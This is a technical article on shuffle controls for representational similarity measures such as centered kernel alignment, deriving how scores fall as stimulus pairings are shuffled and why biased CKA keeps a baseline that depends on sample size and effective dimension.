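# Shuffle controls for representation-similarity measures: testing whether a score depends on matching stimuli

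## Comparing two representations of the same stimuli

Representational similarity measures compare how two systems respond to the same stimuli. The systems can be two neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain; the stimuli are usually images, sentences or sounds. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys such comparisons across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. A shuffle control tests whether a measure's score depends on matching stimuli. The researcher randomly reorders one system's responses, so that they no longer line up with the other system's, and computes the score again. The reordering breaks the correspondence "while preserving the representations themselves", as *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) puts it. If the score barely changes, it did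 not depend much on the correspondence.

Suppose a layer of an image-recognition network and an area of visual cortex score 0.3 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The two may respond similarly to the same images. But any two data sets of that size and general character might also score about 0.3, in which case the score is no evidence of a relationship. We can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone because of how researchers compute it.

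### From responses to a CKA score

The comparison starts with two representation matrices. Each is a table of responses with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, voxel or sensor (a voxel is one of the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures). Much of the current interest in shuffle controls comes from a comparison in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), which used functional MRI responses to 720 classes of object. The first participant's primary visual cortex (V1) supplied 1,049 voxels, so the brain's table has 720 rows, one per class, and 1,049 columns. The neural network's table also has 720 rows, with one column for each unit in the chosen layer.

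The two tables are linked by their rows, which are paired so that the same row in each table holds the response to the same stimulus. Their columns have no such correspondence, so the network's seventh unit need not match the seventh voxel. Without the row pairing, there would be no way to tell which response pattern in one table goes with which in the other.

The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean over all stimuli, which leaves each unit's departures from its own average. This removes any response that is the same for every image, such as a general rise in activity whenever a picture appears.

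The next step is to compute the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between stimuli. If $X$ is the centred representation matrix of the first system, its Gram matrix is $K = XX^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive when stimuli $i$ and $j$ shift the responses from their average in the same direction, and negative when they shift them in opposite directions. With 720 images, $K$ is 720 by 720 regardless of how many columns $X$ has. The second system's matrix, $L = YY^\top$, is the same size, so a researcher can compare the two entry by entry. In *Tests of independence and Beyond*, Josse and Holmes (2014) similarly describe two sets of variables as related if the observations occupy similar relative positions in both.

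Multiplying matching entries and adding up the products gives, after a scaling, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a statistic for testing independence. For centred tables and plain inner products,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}\operatorname{cov}(x_a,y_b)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of stimuli, $x_a$ is a column of $X$ and $y_b$ a column of $Y$. The second equality, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put at the centre of their account, gives HSIC two readings. It measures how well the systems agree about pairs of stimuli, and it is also the sum of squared covariances between every column of one table and every column of the other. Squares are never negative, so small accidental covariances pile up instead of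 cancelling, and this is the root of the bias in standard CKA.

HSIC grows with the scale of the data, so Kornblith and colleagues divide it by what each system yields when compared with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

Written this way, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. *SOTAlign* (2026) includes a short proof. The value lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if every column of one table has zero covariance with every column of the other, which hardly ever happens in a finite sample. This version is linear CKA, but researchers can replace the inner product with another kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two response patterns). The most common choice is the radial basis function, which falls off with distance and can give more weight to close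 neighbours.

A raw CKA value may mean little on its own. Suppose two systems each have a single unit, and their centred responses to the same three images are 1, 0 and −1 in the first system and 0, 1 and −1 in the second. The only entry that is non-zero in both Gram matrices is that of the third image with itself, and CKA is 0.25. (With one column per table, CKA is the squared correlation, here 0.5 squared.) Across all possible orders of the second unit's responses, the score is 1 for some orders and 0.25 for the rest. Because 0.25 is the lowest possible score for these data, it should not be read as modest agreement.

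CKA is designed to ignore some differences between systems. Rotating the whole cloud of response patterns changes no inner product, so the score stays the same, and multiplying an entire table by a constant cancels in the division. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, as they proved, a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two full-rank tables with at least as many columns as rows, whatever the responses in them. The V1 table, with 1,049 voxels for 720 images, has that shape. The drawback of this sensitivity is that directions with large variance dominate the score.

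Linear CKA on centred data is the RV coefficient, which Escoufier named in 1973 as a generalisation of squared correlation to groups of variables. Five years before CKA was used in deep learning, Josse and Holmes warned that a high RV value does not always mean a significant relationship, because the value depends on the sample size and on the covariance structure of each table. They recommended permutation tests, which reorder the rows of one matrix many times, so the shuffle control is older than its use on neural networks.

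### Other measures

CKA is one of many similarity measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) built the *ReSi* benchmark, which covers 24 measures, and they stress that no general ground truth exists for how similar two representations are. Five alternatives to CKA recur in work on shuffling, and all of them need paired rows.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, also compares the systems through pairs of stimuli. For each system, it computes the dissimilarity between the responses to each pair, commonly as one minus their correlation. It then correlates the two systems' dissimilarity matrices, often by rank. RSA doesn't fit a map from model to brain, but *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) cautions that it is still sensitive to whatever structure dominates both matrices.

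Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the columns in each table, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. A common summary is the average correlation across pairs. Invertible linear transformations of either table don't change these correlations, so CCA has the problem with wide tables that Kornblith and colleagues described.

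Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible. A small distance means high similarity, and some researchers convert the distance to a score with a maximum of 1.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each stimulus, it finds the $k$ closest other stimuli in each system and calculates the fraction that the two lists share, then averages this fraction over all stimuli. It uses distances only to identify these neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) sets $k$ to 10.

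Regression predicts each column of one system from the columns of the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. Unlike CKA, the score depends on which system is the predictor: a network may predict a brain area better than the area predicts the network. With many predictors and few stimuli, the fit can look good by chance unless the researcher scores it on stimuli left out of the fitting.

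These measures often agree in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared RSA with CKA across brain regions during scene viewing and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in a lateral part of visual cortex and lower alignment in early visual areas, which the study attributed to CKA's weighting of dominant components. Such agreement suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of measure, but it doesn't show what produces the scores, because the same unwanted influence can affect both measures.

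### What can raise a score

A high similarity score may come from agreement on individual stimuli. For example, both systems may represent one photograph of a dog as similar to a photograph of a fox but different from another photograph of a dog. Swapping the responses to any two of these images in one system would then lower the score.

The systems may instead agree only on something coarse. A network and a brain area could both separate animals from tools but arrange the animals in unrelated ways. Slow change over time can have the same effect. If a film changes slowly from scene to scene and a brain signal drifts over the same minutes, neighbouring rows will resemble each other in both tables. The pairing still matters in these cases, but only down to the level of the group or the stretch of time, so exchanging one dog for another lowers the score only slightly.

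Then there are properties that each data set has on its own: the number of stimuli, the number of columns, and the way variance spreads over directions. A common summary of that spread is the effective dimension, which *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses under the name participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, that is, the variances along its principal directions. If all the variance lies along one direction the value is 1, and if it spreads evenly over ten the value is 10. No reordering of the rows can change any of these properties, because none of them refers to the other system.

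Stimulus-driven similarity is the part of a score that depends on the two systems responding to the same stimuli in related ways. It includes agreement on individual images and on categories, but not the effects of each table's own properties. Phrases such as "generic shared variance" do not make this distinction clear. Murphy and colleagues, for example, suggest that standard CKA is partly sensitive to a generalised neural response, such as the fMRI pattern typical of looking at images, which could mean several things. A response identical for all images cannot contribute, since centring removes it. A component that varies with category or time in both systems is shared variance, and randomly reordering all the rows of one table destroys it. Two tables with similar effective dimensions can also score high without sharing any variance. Shared categories require a shuffle within each category,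 whereas a baseline due to size and dimension requires a correction to the measure.

Even when two representations agree on individual stimuli, the agreement may come from similarities among the inputs rather than from what the networks learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two "random" networks by adding different heavy noise to the weights of a trained image network. On 20 small images, the first layers of the two noisy networks scored 0.99 on CKA, while those of the original network and a version trained further on similar images scored 0.95. Images with similar pixels tend to stay close together in early layers, whatever the weights. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each Gram matrix that pixel similarity predicts, the order reversed, with 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained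 pair. Twenty images are too few for a reliable estimate of the effect, but the example shows that networks can represent the same stimuli similarly without having learned the same thing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also notes that a score from a finite set of stimuli generally applies only to that set.

### What depends on the answer

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, computed CKA between fMRI responses to natural scenes and the layers of 630 AI models. Models with better benchmark results had higher brain alignment, with a correlation of 0.89 across 36 language models and 0.53 across 594 vision models. They present this as evidence of "convergent evolution" between artificial and biological systems. That interpretation holds only if the differences in CKA come from how the models respond to the scenes. If better models also have wider layers or a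 higher effective dimension, those properties could produce the same correlation.

Shen and colleagues also report that the alignment patterns barely differed between participants, with correlations of 0.997 or more for language models, and interpret this as a sign of universal principles. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores that mostly tracked the models' own properties would agree across participants just as well. Similar doubts apply to claims that networks converge as they grow, which Gröger and colleagues re-examined with shuffled data.

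Researchers also use CKA as a training objective. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained vision networks to match recordings from a late stage of the monkey visual system, with CKA as part of the training loss. In distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one, *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses one minus CKA as a distance between the two. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026) includes a CKA loss in a system that uses electrical recordings from the scalp to retrieve the image a person saw. Such training can raise the score by making the network respond to each image more as the brain does, but with the standard estimate, merely spreading the network's variance over more directions can also raise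 it.

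## How the shuffle test works and what curve to expect

Mismatching the stimuli should lower a network's CKA with a brain area if the network responds to each image much as the brain does, but not if the score is high only because the network's variance spreads over many directions. In a full shuffle, the researcher randomly reorders all the rows of one representation matrix and compares the score before and after. In a partial shuffle, the researcher reorders only a chosen fraction $p$ of the rows, and can increase $p$ to see how the score changes as fewer stimuli match.

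### The procedure

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, shuffled the pairing between images and their descriptions. Their steps work for any two representation matrices with $n$ paired rows:

1. Compute the score on the intact matrices and call it $s$.
2. Choose a fraction $p$ and draw $pn$ rows at random, rounding down.
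3. Permute the drawn rows among themselves in one matrix. Leave its other rows, and the whole of the second matrix, as they are.
4. Recompute the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws. Schnaus and colleagues used 100 draws at each level.
6. Move to the next value of $p$. They used 21 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1.
7. Plot the mean score, and its spread over the draws, against $p$.

The plot is the shuffle curve. It starts at the intact score $s$ and ends, at $p=1$, at the shuffle baseline $b$.

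The shuffle has to move whole rows, so that the matrix keeps its contents and covariances and only the pairing changes. Shuffling each column separately would also destroy the covariances, so a fall in the score could come from either change. For the same reason, any preprocessing that depends on row order, such as removing slow drift from a brain signal, has to come before the shuffle. With CKA, the Gram matrix does not need to be recomputed, because applying the same permutation to its rows and columns gives the shuffled version.

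Papers differ on what "shuffling 10% of the rows" means. A random permutation leaves one row in its old place on average, however many rows it covers. This is negligible with 5,000 stimuli, but with 20, a 10% shuffle permutes only two rows, and half of the draws change nothing. Slawski, Diao and Ben-David (2019), in *A Pseudo-Likelihood Approach to Linear Regression with Partially Shuffled Data*, avoid this problem by considering only permutations that move exactly $k$ rows. Another choice is whether to draw new rows at each level or build each larger shuffle on the previous one. Saxena and Lyzinski (2022), in *Lost in the Shuffle*, used such a nested sequence in a related problem about networks. Nesting gives a smoother curve from few draws, but an unlucky early draw affects all the later points.

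### Why the signal should fall as (1−p)²

Schnaus and colleagues report that similarity falls steadily as the shuffled fraction grows, but they don't predict the shape of the fall. We can derive it ourselves from the definition of the score. If $K$ and $L$ are the centred Gram matrices and $\pi$ is the permutation, the numerator of CKA after a shuffle is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,L_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

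No reordering affects the denominator.

Each off-diagonal entry of a Gram matrix belongs to two stimuli. If both stay in place, $K_{ij}$ still multiplies $L_{ij}$, and the pair contributes what it did before. If either one moves, $K_{ij}$ multiplies an entry that belongs to some other pair. Averaged over many draws, those products contribute about what they would after a full shuffle. The outcome therefore depends on how many pairs survive. With $m=pn$ rows drawn, the probability that both members of a pair stay is

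$$\frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}\approx(1-p)^2.$$

With 5,000 stimuli and a 20% shuffle, 4,000 stimuli stay in place but only 64% of the pairs survive. Weighting the intact score and the baseline by the share of surviving and broken pairs gives the expected curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(p)]\approx(1-p)^2s+\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]b=b+(1-p)^2(s-b).$$

We get the same result if we treat the numerator as a sum of squared covariances. When a fraction $p$ of the rows no longer match, each covariance shrinks on average to $1-p$ times its old value, and squaring gives a factor of $(1-p)^2$. The shuffle also creates accidental covariances, which produce the baseline.

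The formula is an approximation that assumes there are many stimuli, so that rows that happen to land back in place don't matter. It also assumes that the stimuli evoke responses of similar overall strength, which matters for the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of the centred response to stimulus $i$, and because it involves only one stimulus, it stays matched with probability $1-p$. When all these lengths are similar, it doesn't matter which ones are multiplied together, so the diagonal adds the same amount at every level of shuffling. But if a few images evoke unusually strong responses in both systems, the diagonal adds a part that falls only as $1-p$, and the curve lies above the one the formula predicts. If a single image dominates both tables, the whole signal falls in a straight line.

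RSA also works on pairs. A shuffle changes which dissimilarities are paired with each other, but not their values or ranks, so the same argument applies to both the ordinary and the rank correlation. The exception here is a stimulus that differs from nearly all the others in both systems. Its high average dissimilarity keeps contributing to the correlation as long as that stimulus stays in place, even if the others are shuffled.

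Neighbour overlap fits the formula better. Schnaus and colleagues write mutual nearest neighbours as a sum over pairs of stimuli, counting a pair when stimulus $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of stimulus $i$ in both systems. A stimulus is never its own neighbour, so the diagonal adds nothing to the sum. Gröger and colleagues prove that the baseline is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ stimuli.

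### Measures that add up one stimulus at a time

Some scores, such as the correlation between one chosen unit and one chosen voxel, are averages over single stimuli. Slawski and colleagues describe each row of partially shuffled data as a correct match with probability $1-p$ and an unrelated pairing otherwise. An average over rows therefore moves in a straight line from its matched value to its mismatched value as $p$ increases, and the signal is proportional to $1-p$.

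With regression, the curve depends on whether the rows are shuffled before or after the model is fitted. Suppose a linear model predicts a voxel from a network and explains a share $R^2$ of the variance. If the researcher shuffles a share $p$ of the rows and then refits the model, the slopes are multiplied by $1-p$ and the explained variance by $(1-p)^2$, leaving overfitting aside. If the researcher fits the model to intact data and shuffles only the test rows, the score becomes $(1-2p)R^2$. This score reaches zero when half the rows are shuffled and $-R^2$ when all are, because predictions for the wrong stimulus have larger errors than always guessing the mean. For a model that explains 40% of the variance, refitting would give scores of 0.1 at half shuffle and 0 at full shuffle, while keeping the original fit would give 0 and −0.4.

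### A check against published numbers

*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) includes a shuffle curve that can test the formula. The paper compares DINOv2, an image network trained without captions or labels, with a version of the language model RoBERTa that turns sentences into vectors. The stimuli were 5,000 COCO photographs, each paired with a caption. The score was $s=0.72$ with the pairs intact and $b=0.01$ with them fully shuffled. These two values determine the formula's predictions for every partial shuffle, with no other parameters to fit.

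| Rows shuffled | CKA in Maniparambil and colleagues | Predicted with (1−p)² | Predicted with (1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | sets $s$ | sets $s$ |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.01 | sets $b$ | sets $b$ |

The squared formula matches three of the four middle values to two decimals and misses the other by 0.01, which rounding in the endpoints could explain. The straight line is far from all four. These values come from one pair of networks and one large set of stimuli, with a baseline close to zero, so the agreement may be looser for a few hundred noisy brain responses. Still, the match suggests that the pair-counting argument explains most of the curve's shape.

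### Reading a falling curve

Shuffling half the rows should remove three quarters of the signal. A 10% shuffle should already remove 19%, while going from 80% to 100% removes only the last 4%. The curve is steepest at the start, so a working test of CKA should not show a gentle early decline followed by a sharp drop. If it does, I would first suspect the code, which may be moving fewer rows than intended. A researcher who can test only a few shuffle levels should put most of them below 50%, where the curve changes fastest.

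Under the formula, the curve's two endpoints determine every point between them, whatever the source of the similarity. If a network and a brain area agree only on coarse categories, a moved row will sometimes replace another from its own category, which lowers the score only slightly. This happens just as often in a full shuffle, so the baseline already includes the effect, and the curve has the same shape as it would if the two systems agreed on every image. Most of the evidence is therefore in the gap between $s$ and $b$. The middle of the curve is mainly useful for checking the code and the influence of a few extreme stimuli.

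Another experiment in the same paper shows that the agreement between the image and caption networks goes beyond broad categories. Maniparambil and colleagues gave an algorithm 320 correct pairs and asked it to match 500 further images with their captions by finding the order that maximised CKA. With DINOv2, it matched 66% of them correctly. Matching by broad category alone, such as knowing only that a picture shows an animal, would score far lower.

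The same arithmetic applies when rows are mismatched by accident, for instance because a file of brain responses is sorted differently from the file of images. Saxena and Lyzinski tested whether two maps of the connections between 1,085 brain regions came from the same person when some of the region labels might be wrong. Their test also compares pairs, since each possible connection involves two regions. With 350 labels scrambled, about 68% of the regions keep their place but only 46% of the pairs do. When the test allowed for many more wrong labels than there were, it became too conservative to distinguish two different people. In a similarity study, a sorting error affecting a tenth of the stimuli would remove nearly a fifth of the signal, and the score alone would not reveal the error.

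### Reading a flat curve

A flat curve means that $s$ and $b$ are about equal, either because the measure is insensitive to the pairing, as CCA is with wide tables, or because the measure works properly and the two systems have no stimulus-driven similarity. Murphy and colleagues shuffled fMRI responses in steps and found a declining curve for primary visual cortex and a flat one for an area that responds to scenes. The flat curve alone doesn't show whether the second area has no stimulus-driven similarity to the network or the measure failed to detect it.

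Distinguishing the two explanations requires running the same analysis on a positive control, a pair of representation matrices known to be related. If the control's curve falls while the curve of interest stays flat, the measure can detect pairing, and the data are the more likely explanation. If both curves stay flat, the problem is in the measure or the code.

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights make a convenient control. *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained three copies of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on small photographs in 100 classes. Linear CKA between their last layers before the output was 0.852. If the baseline is near zero, shuffling half the images should lower this to about 0.21.

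These networks also show how a measure can fail the control. *Measured or Real?* correlated each dimension of one copy with the same-numbered dimension of another and found an agreement of only 0.003, because training doesn't assign particular features to particular dimensions. After a rotation was fitted on half the test images, agreement on the other half was 0.813. A researcher who ran the shuffle test without the rotation would see a flat line near zero and might conclude that two closely related networks had nothing in common.

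A control needs to resemble the data being tested, and two copies of ResNet-18 are a much easier case than 720 noisy fMRI patterns. A measure that detects a similarity of 0.85 might still miss one of 0.05. A stricter control would add noise to a copy of the fMRI table and run the shuffle test on the original and the copy, increasing the noise until the curve is flat. The highest noise level at which the curve still falls indicates how weak a relationship the test can detect with that number of stimuli and voxels.

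### Shuffling a ranking of models

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used shuffled data to answer a different question in *FLARE*, a method for choosing a text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector, when no labelled examples are available. FLARE scores a model by how much its vector for a text reduces uncertainty about the vectors that other models give for the same text. It estimates this with normalizing flows, neural networks that assign an exact probability density to a vector. One flow learns the density of another model's vectors alone, and a second learns their density given the scored model's vector. The score for a text is the difference between the two log densities.

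Jiang and colleagues ranked eight models this way on eleven datasets and compared each ranking with the models' performance on labelled tasks. They then shuffled the pairing of source and target vectors among a fraction of the evaluation texts and ranked the models again. The vertical axis of their curve shows rank correlation with task performance. Neither $(1-p)^2$ nor $1-p$ applies to it, because a ranking can stay the same when every score falls sharply and can change when the scores fall only slightly.

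The mean rank correlation over the eleven datasets was 0.70 on intact data, 0.02 with 10% of the texts shuffled, −0.34 with 40% shuffled, and about −0.40 with all of them shuffled. Jiang and colleagues conclude that FLARE depends on the correct pairing rather than on properties of each set of vectors alone. The drop supports the claim that FLARE depends on pairing, but the negative values are a problem for the claim that it does not depend on those properties. If shuffled scores held no information about the models, the correlations should scatter around zero, yet ten of the eleven datasets ended below it.

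A likely explanation is that the shuffled scores still rank the models, but upside down. The flows learned from intact pairs, and the shuffle affected only the evaluation texts, as with the regression model tested on shuffled rows. A source model that normally predicts the target well gives sharp predictions, and sharp predictions do worst when they concern the wrong text. We can work this out for the simplest case, where source and target are single standardised, normally distributed numbers with correlation $\rho$. The expected score is

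$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)-p\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

On intact data, a model with $\rho=0.9$ scores 0.83 and one with $\rho=0.6$ scores 0.22. At full shuffle they score −3.43 and −0.34, so the better model now scores lower. The order flips at a shuffle of about 16%, which is at least consistent with how early the correlations in FLARE collapse. On this account, a negative correlation is a delayed effect of the real pairing, which the flows learned during training.

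But the evidence for any particular value is weak. With eight models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.38 when there is no relationship, and all eleven datasets use the same eight models. On one classification dataset, the correlation went from −0.36 at 10% shuffled to 0.48 at 20% and −0.48 at 40%. Two of the models are also much smaller than the other six and have the lowest FLARE scores on intact data, so a shuffle that only changed the ranking by placing those two highest would account for much of the reversal. The exception at full shuffle was a set of scientific abstracts, where the correlation was still 0.48. This was the smallest dataset, with 2,610 training texts, and its flows may have learned less sharp predictions.

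Retraining the flows on shuffled pairs would test the explanation. These flows would have nothing to learn from the source vector, so every model's score should drop to about zero, and the correlation with task performance should disappear rather than reverse.

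## Why similarity can stay high after a full shuffle

The standard estimate of CKA stays above zero after a full shuffle breaks the match between two systems, even when the code is correct. Researchers call it biased CKA for this reason. The score that remains after shuffling, called the shuffle baseline, depends on the number of stimuli and on how each system's variance spreads over directions.

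### Every possible shuffle of four stimuli

Suppose two systems each have one unit, and both units respond 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the same four images. With only one unit per system, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' responses, so the score before shuffling is 1. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, so we can compute the score for every one.

| Correlation | CKA | Number of orders |
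|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 or −0.8 | 0.64 | 6 |
| 0.6 or −0.6 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.4 or −0.4 | 0.16 | 8 |
| 0.2 or −0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Across the 24 orders, the correlations average to 0 because each positive value has a negative counterpart. Their squares are never negative, so they can't cancel, and they average 1/3. Only two of the orders give a score of 0.

More stimuli lower this average. With one unit per system it is $1/(n-1)$, or 0.01 for 101 images. More units raise it, because each unit adds a column and the numerator of CKA sums the squared accidental covariances between columns. For independent noise with unit variance, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected sum is $d_xd_y/(n-1)$, or $1/(n-1)$ for each pair of columns, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of columns. The denominator grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{d_xd_y}$ while there are many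 more stimuli than columns, so CKA rises with the number of units.

### The average for any two tables

We can calculate the shuffle baseline exactly even though real columns are neither independent nor equal in variance. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centred Gram matrices. Centring makes each row of $K$ sum to zero, so all its entries sum to zero. The diagonal entries, which are squared lengths, sum to $\operatorname{tr}(K)$, so the off-diagonal entries sum to $-\operatorname{tr}(K)$.

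A random permutation $\pi$ moves diagonal entries of $L$ only to other diagonal positions, where their average is $\operatorname{tr}(L)/n$. The $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries likewise change places among themselves, and their average is $-\operatorname{tr}(L)/(n(n-1))$. The average numerator of CKA is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)}{n(n-1)}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)}{n-1}.$$

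Both parts are positive: the diagonal part multiplies two positive averages, and the off-diagonal part multiplies two negative ones. The shuffle doesn't change the denominator, so the baseline is

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_x\beta_y}}{n-1},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ are the two effective dimensions. The second equality holds because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and $\lVert K\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. In the four-image example both effective dimensions are 1, which gives 1/3 again. Josse and Holmes credit this result to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues, who published it in 1995 for the RV coefficient, the older name for linear CKA.

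With an effective dimension of 100 in both systems, the baseline is 0.14 for 720 stimuli and 0.02 for 5,000. The formula does not include the intact score $s$, so two systems that agree perfectly have the same baseline as two that have nothing in common, if their effective dimensions are the same.

Individual shuffles also stay close to this average. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact First Moments of the RV Coefficient by Invariant Orthogonal Integration*, averaged over all rotations of one set of responses relative to the other instead of over reorderings of the rows. The mean came out the same, and the variance has a simple form:

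$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{2(n-1-\beta_x)(n-1-\beta_y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}.$$

For 720 stimuli and effective dimensions of 100, the scores of unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 0.0017, so nearly all would fall between 0.135 and 0.143. Getting a similar score in every participant is not evidence of a relationship, because the bias is also similar in every participant.

The effective dimension of $n$ centred responses can be anything from 1 to $n-1$, so the baseline ranges from $1/(n-1)$ to 1. When a system's effective dimension is $n-1$, every pair of stimuli is equally dissimilar. Its Gram matrix is then the same in any order, so a shuffle has no effect and CKA is always $\sqrt{\beta/(n-1)}$, where $\beta$ is the effective dimension of the other system. If both systems have effective dimension $n-1$, CKA is 1 however the researcher pairs the rows.

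### Random numbers with a high CKA

Tables of random numbers show how large the effect can get. If a table has $n$ rows and $P$ columns of independent, normally distributed numbers, its effective dimension is about $(n-1)P/(n+P)$. This is close to $P$ when there are far more rows than columns, and close to $n-1$ when there are far more columns than rows. Putting it into the baseline formula gives, apart from a negligible difference, the approximation that Smilde and colleagues published in 2009:

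$$b\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_2}\right)}}.$$

Smilde and colleagues had encountered the problem in a study of gene activity, a field where researchers measure thousands of genes in a few samples. Yao, Zhang and Zou recount in *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* (2020) that the RV coefficient was high in almost every comparison. With 20 samples and 1,000 genes in each table, the approximation gives an RV coefficient of 0.98 for pure noise.

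Murphy and colleagues ran a simulation closer to the sizes common in neural network research. They kept one random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and compared it with random tables of 1,024 rows and $P$ columns, increasing $P$ from 10 to 250,000. No shuffle was necessary, because independent random tables have no pairing to break. Biased CKA depended strongly on $P$, as the approximation predicts:

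| Columns in the second table | Predicted biased CKA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 250,000 | 0.71 |

Murphy and colleagues write that independent random data can drive biased CKA "to its maximum value". In this simulation, CKA levels off at about 0.71 rather than 1 because only one table widens. The other table is fixed, with an effective dimension of about 512, half its number of rows. As the first table widens, all pairs of stimuli in it become almost equally dissimilar, and CKA approaches $\sqrt{512/1023}$. Both tables would have to become very wide for CKA to reach 1.

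*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) confirms the cap with a separate derivation. It considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong noise in many dimensions. CKA between them is at most of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the noise-free representation and $n$ is the number of stimuli. If $k$ is much smaller than $n$, CKA is low even though the representations are related. High-dimensional noise therefore moves biased CKA towards a value that depends on the dimensions of the data and can be above or below the true similarity.

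### Wider layers and larger brain areas

Suppose a researcher uses 720 images to compare a brain area of effective dimension 50 with two network layers, one of effective dimension 100 and the other of 400. The layers' shuffle baselines are 0.10 and 0.20, so even if neither layer has any stimulus-driven similarity to the brain area, the second will score twice as high.

Brain areas of different sizes can also have different baselines after a shuffle. In Murphy and colleagues' first fMRI participant, primary visual cortex has 1,049 voxels and the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, has 154. If the voxels contained only independent noise, primary visual cortex would score about 1.8 times as high as the face area against the same layer. Real voxels are correlated, so the true ratio of the baselines will differ. Width affects the baseline only through effective dimension,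 so copying every column of a table doubles its width but leaves the baseline unchanged.

Gröger and colleagues checked the effect on trained networks from two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg. They compared networks within each family, which share their architecture and training but differ in width. The upper end of the scores from shuffled data rose with the combined width of the two networks, with a correlation of 0.88. Every comparison used the same 1,024 images, so sample size can't explain the rise.

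The same inflation affects systems that really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two systems with $d$ columns each, whose shared signal gives a true CKA of $\rho^2$, the value with unlimited stimuli. They prove that for a fixed number of stimuli, biased CKA approaches 1 as $d$ grows. For moderate widths, adding up the expected squared covariances gives approximately

$$\frac{n\rho^2+d}{n+d}.$$

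When the true CKA is 0.25 and there are as many columns as stimuli, biased CKA is about 0.63. Subtracting the shuffle baseline of 0.5 leaves only 0.13, about half the true value, because bias inflates the denominator of CKA as well as the numerator. A full correction has to change both.

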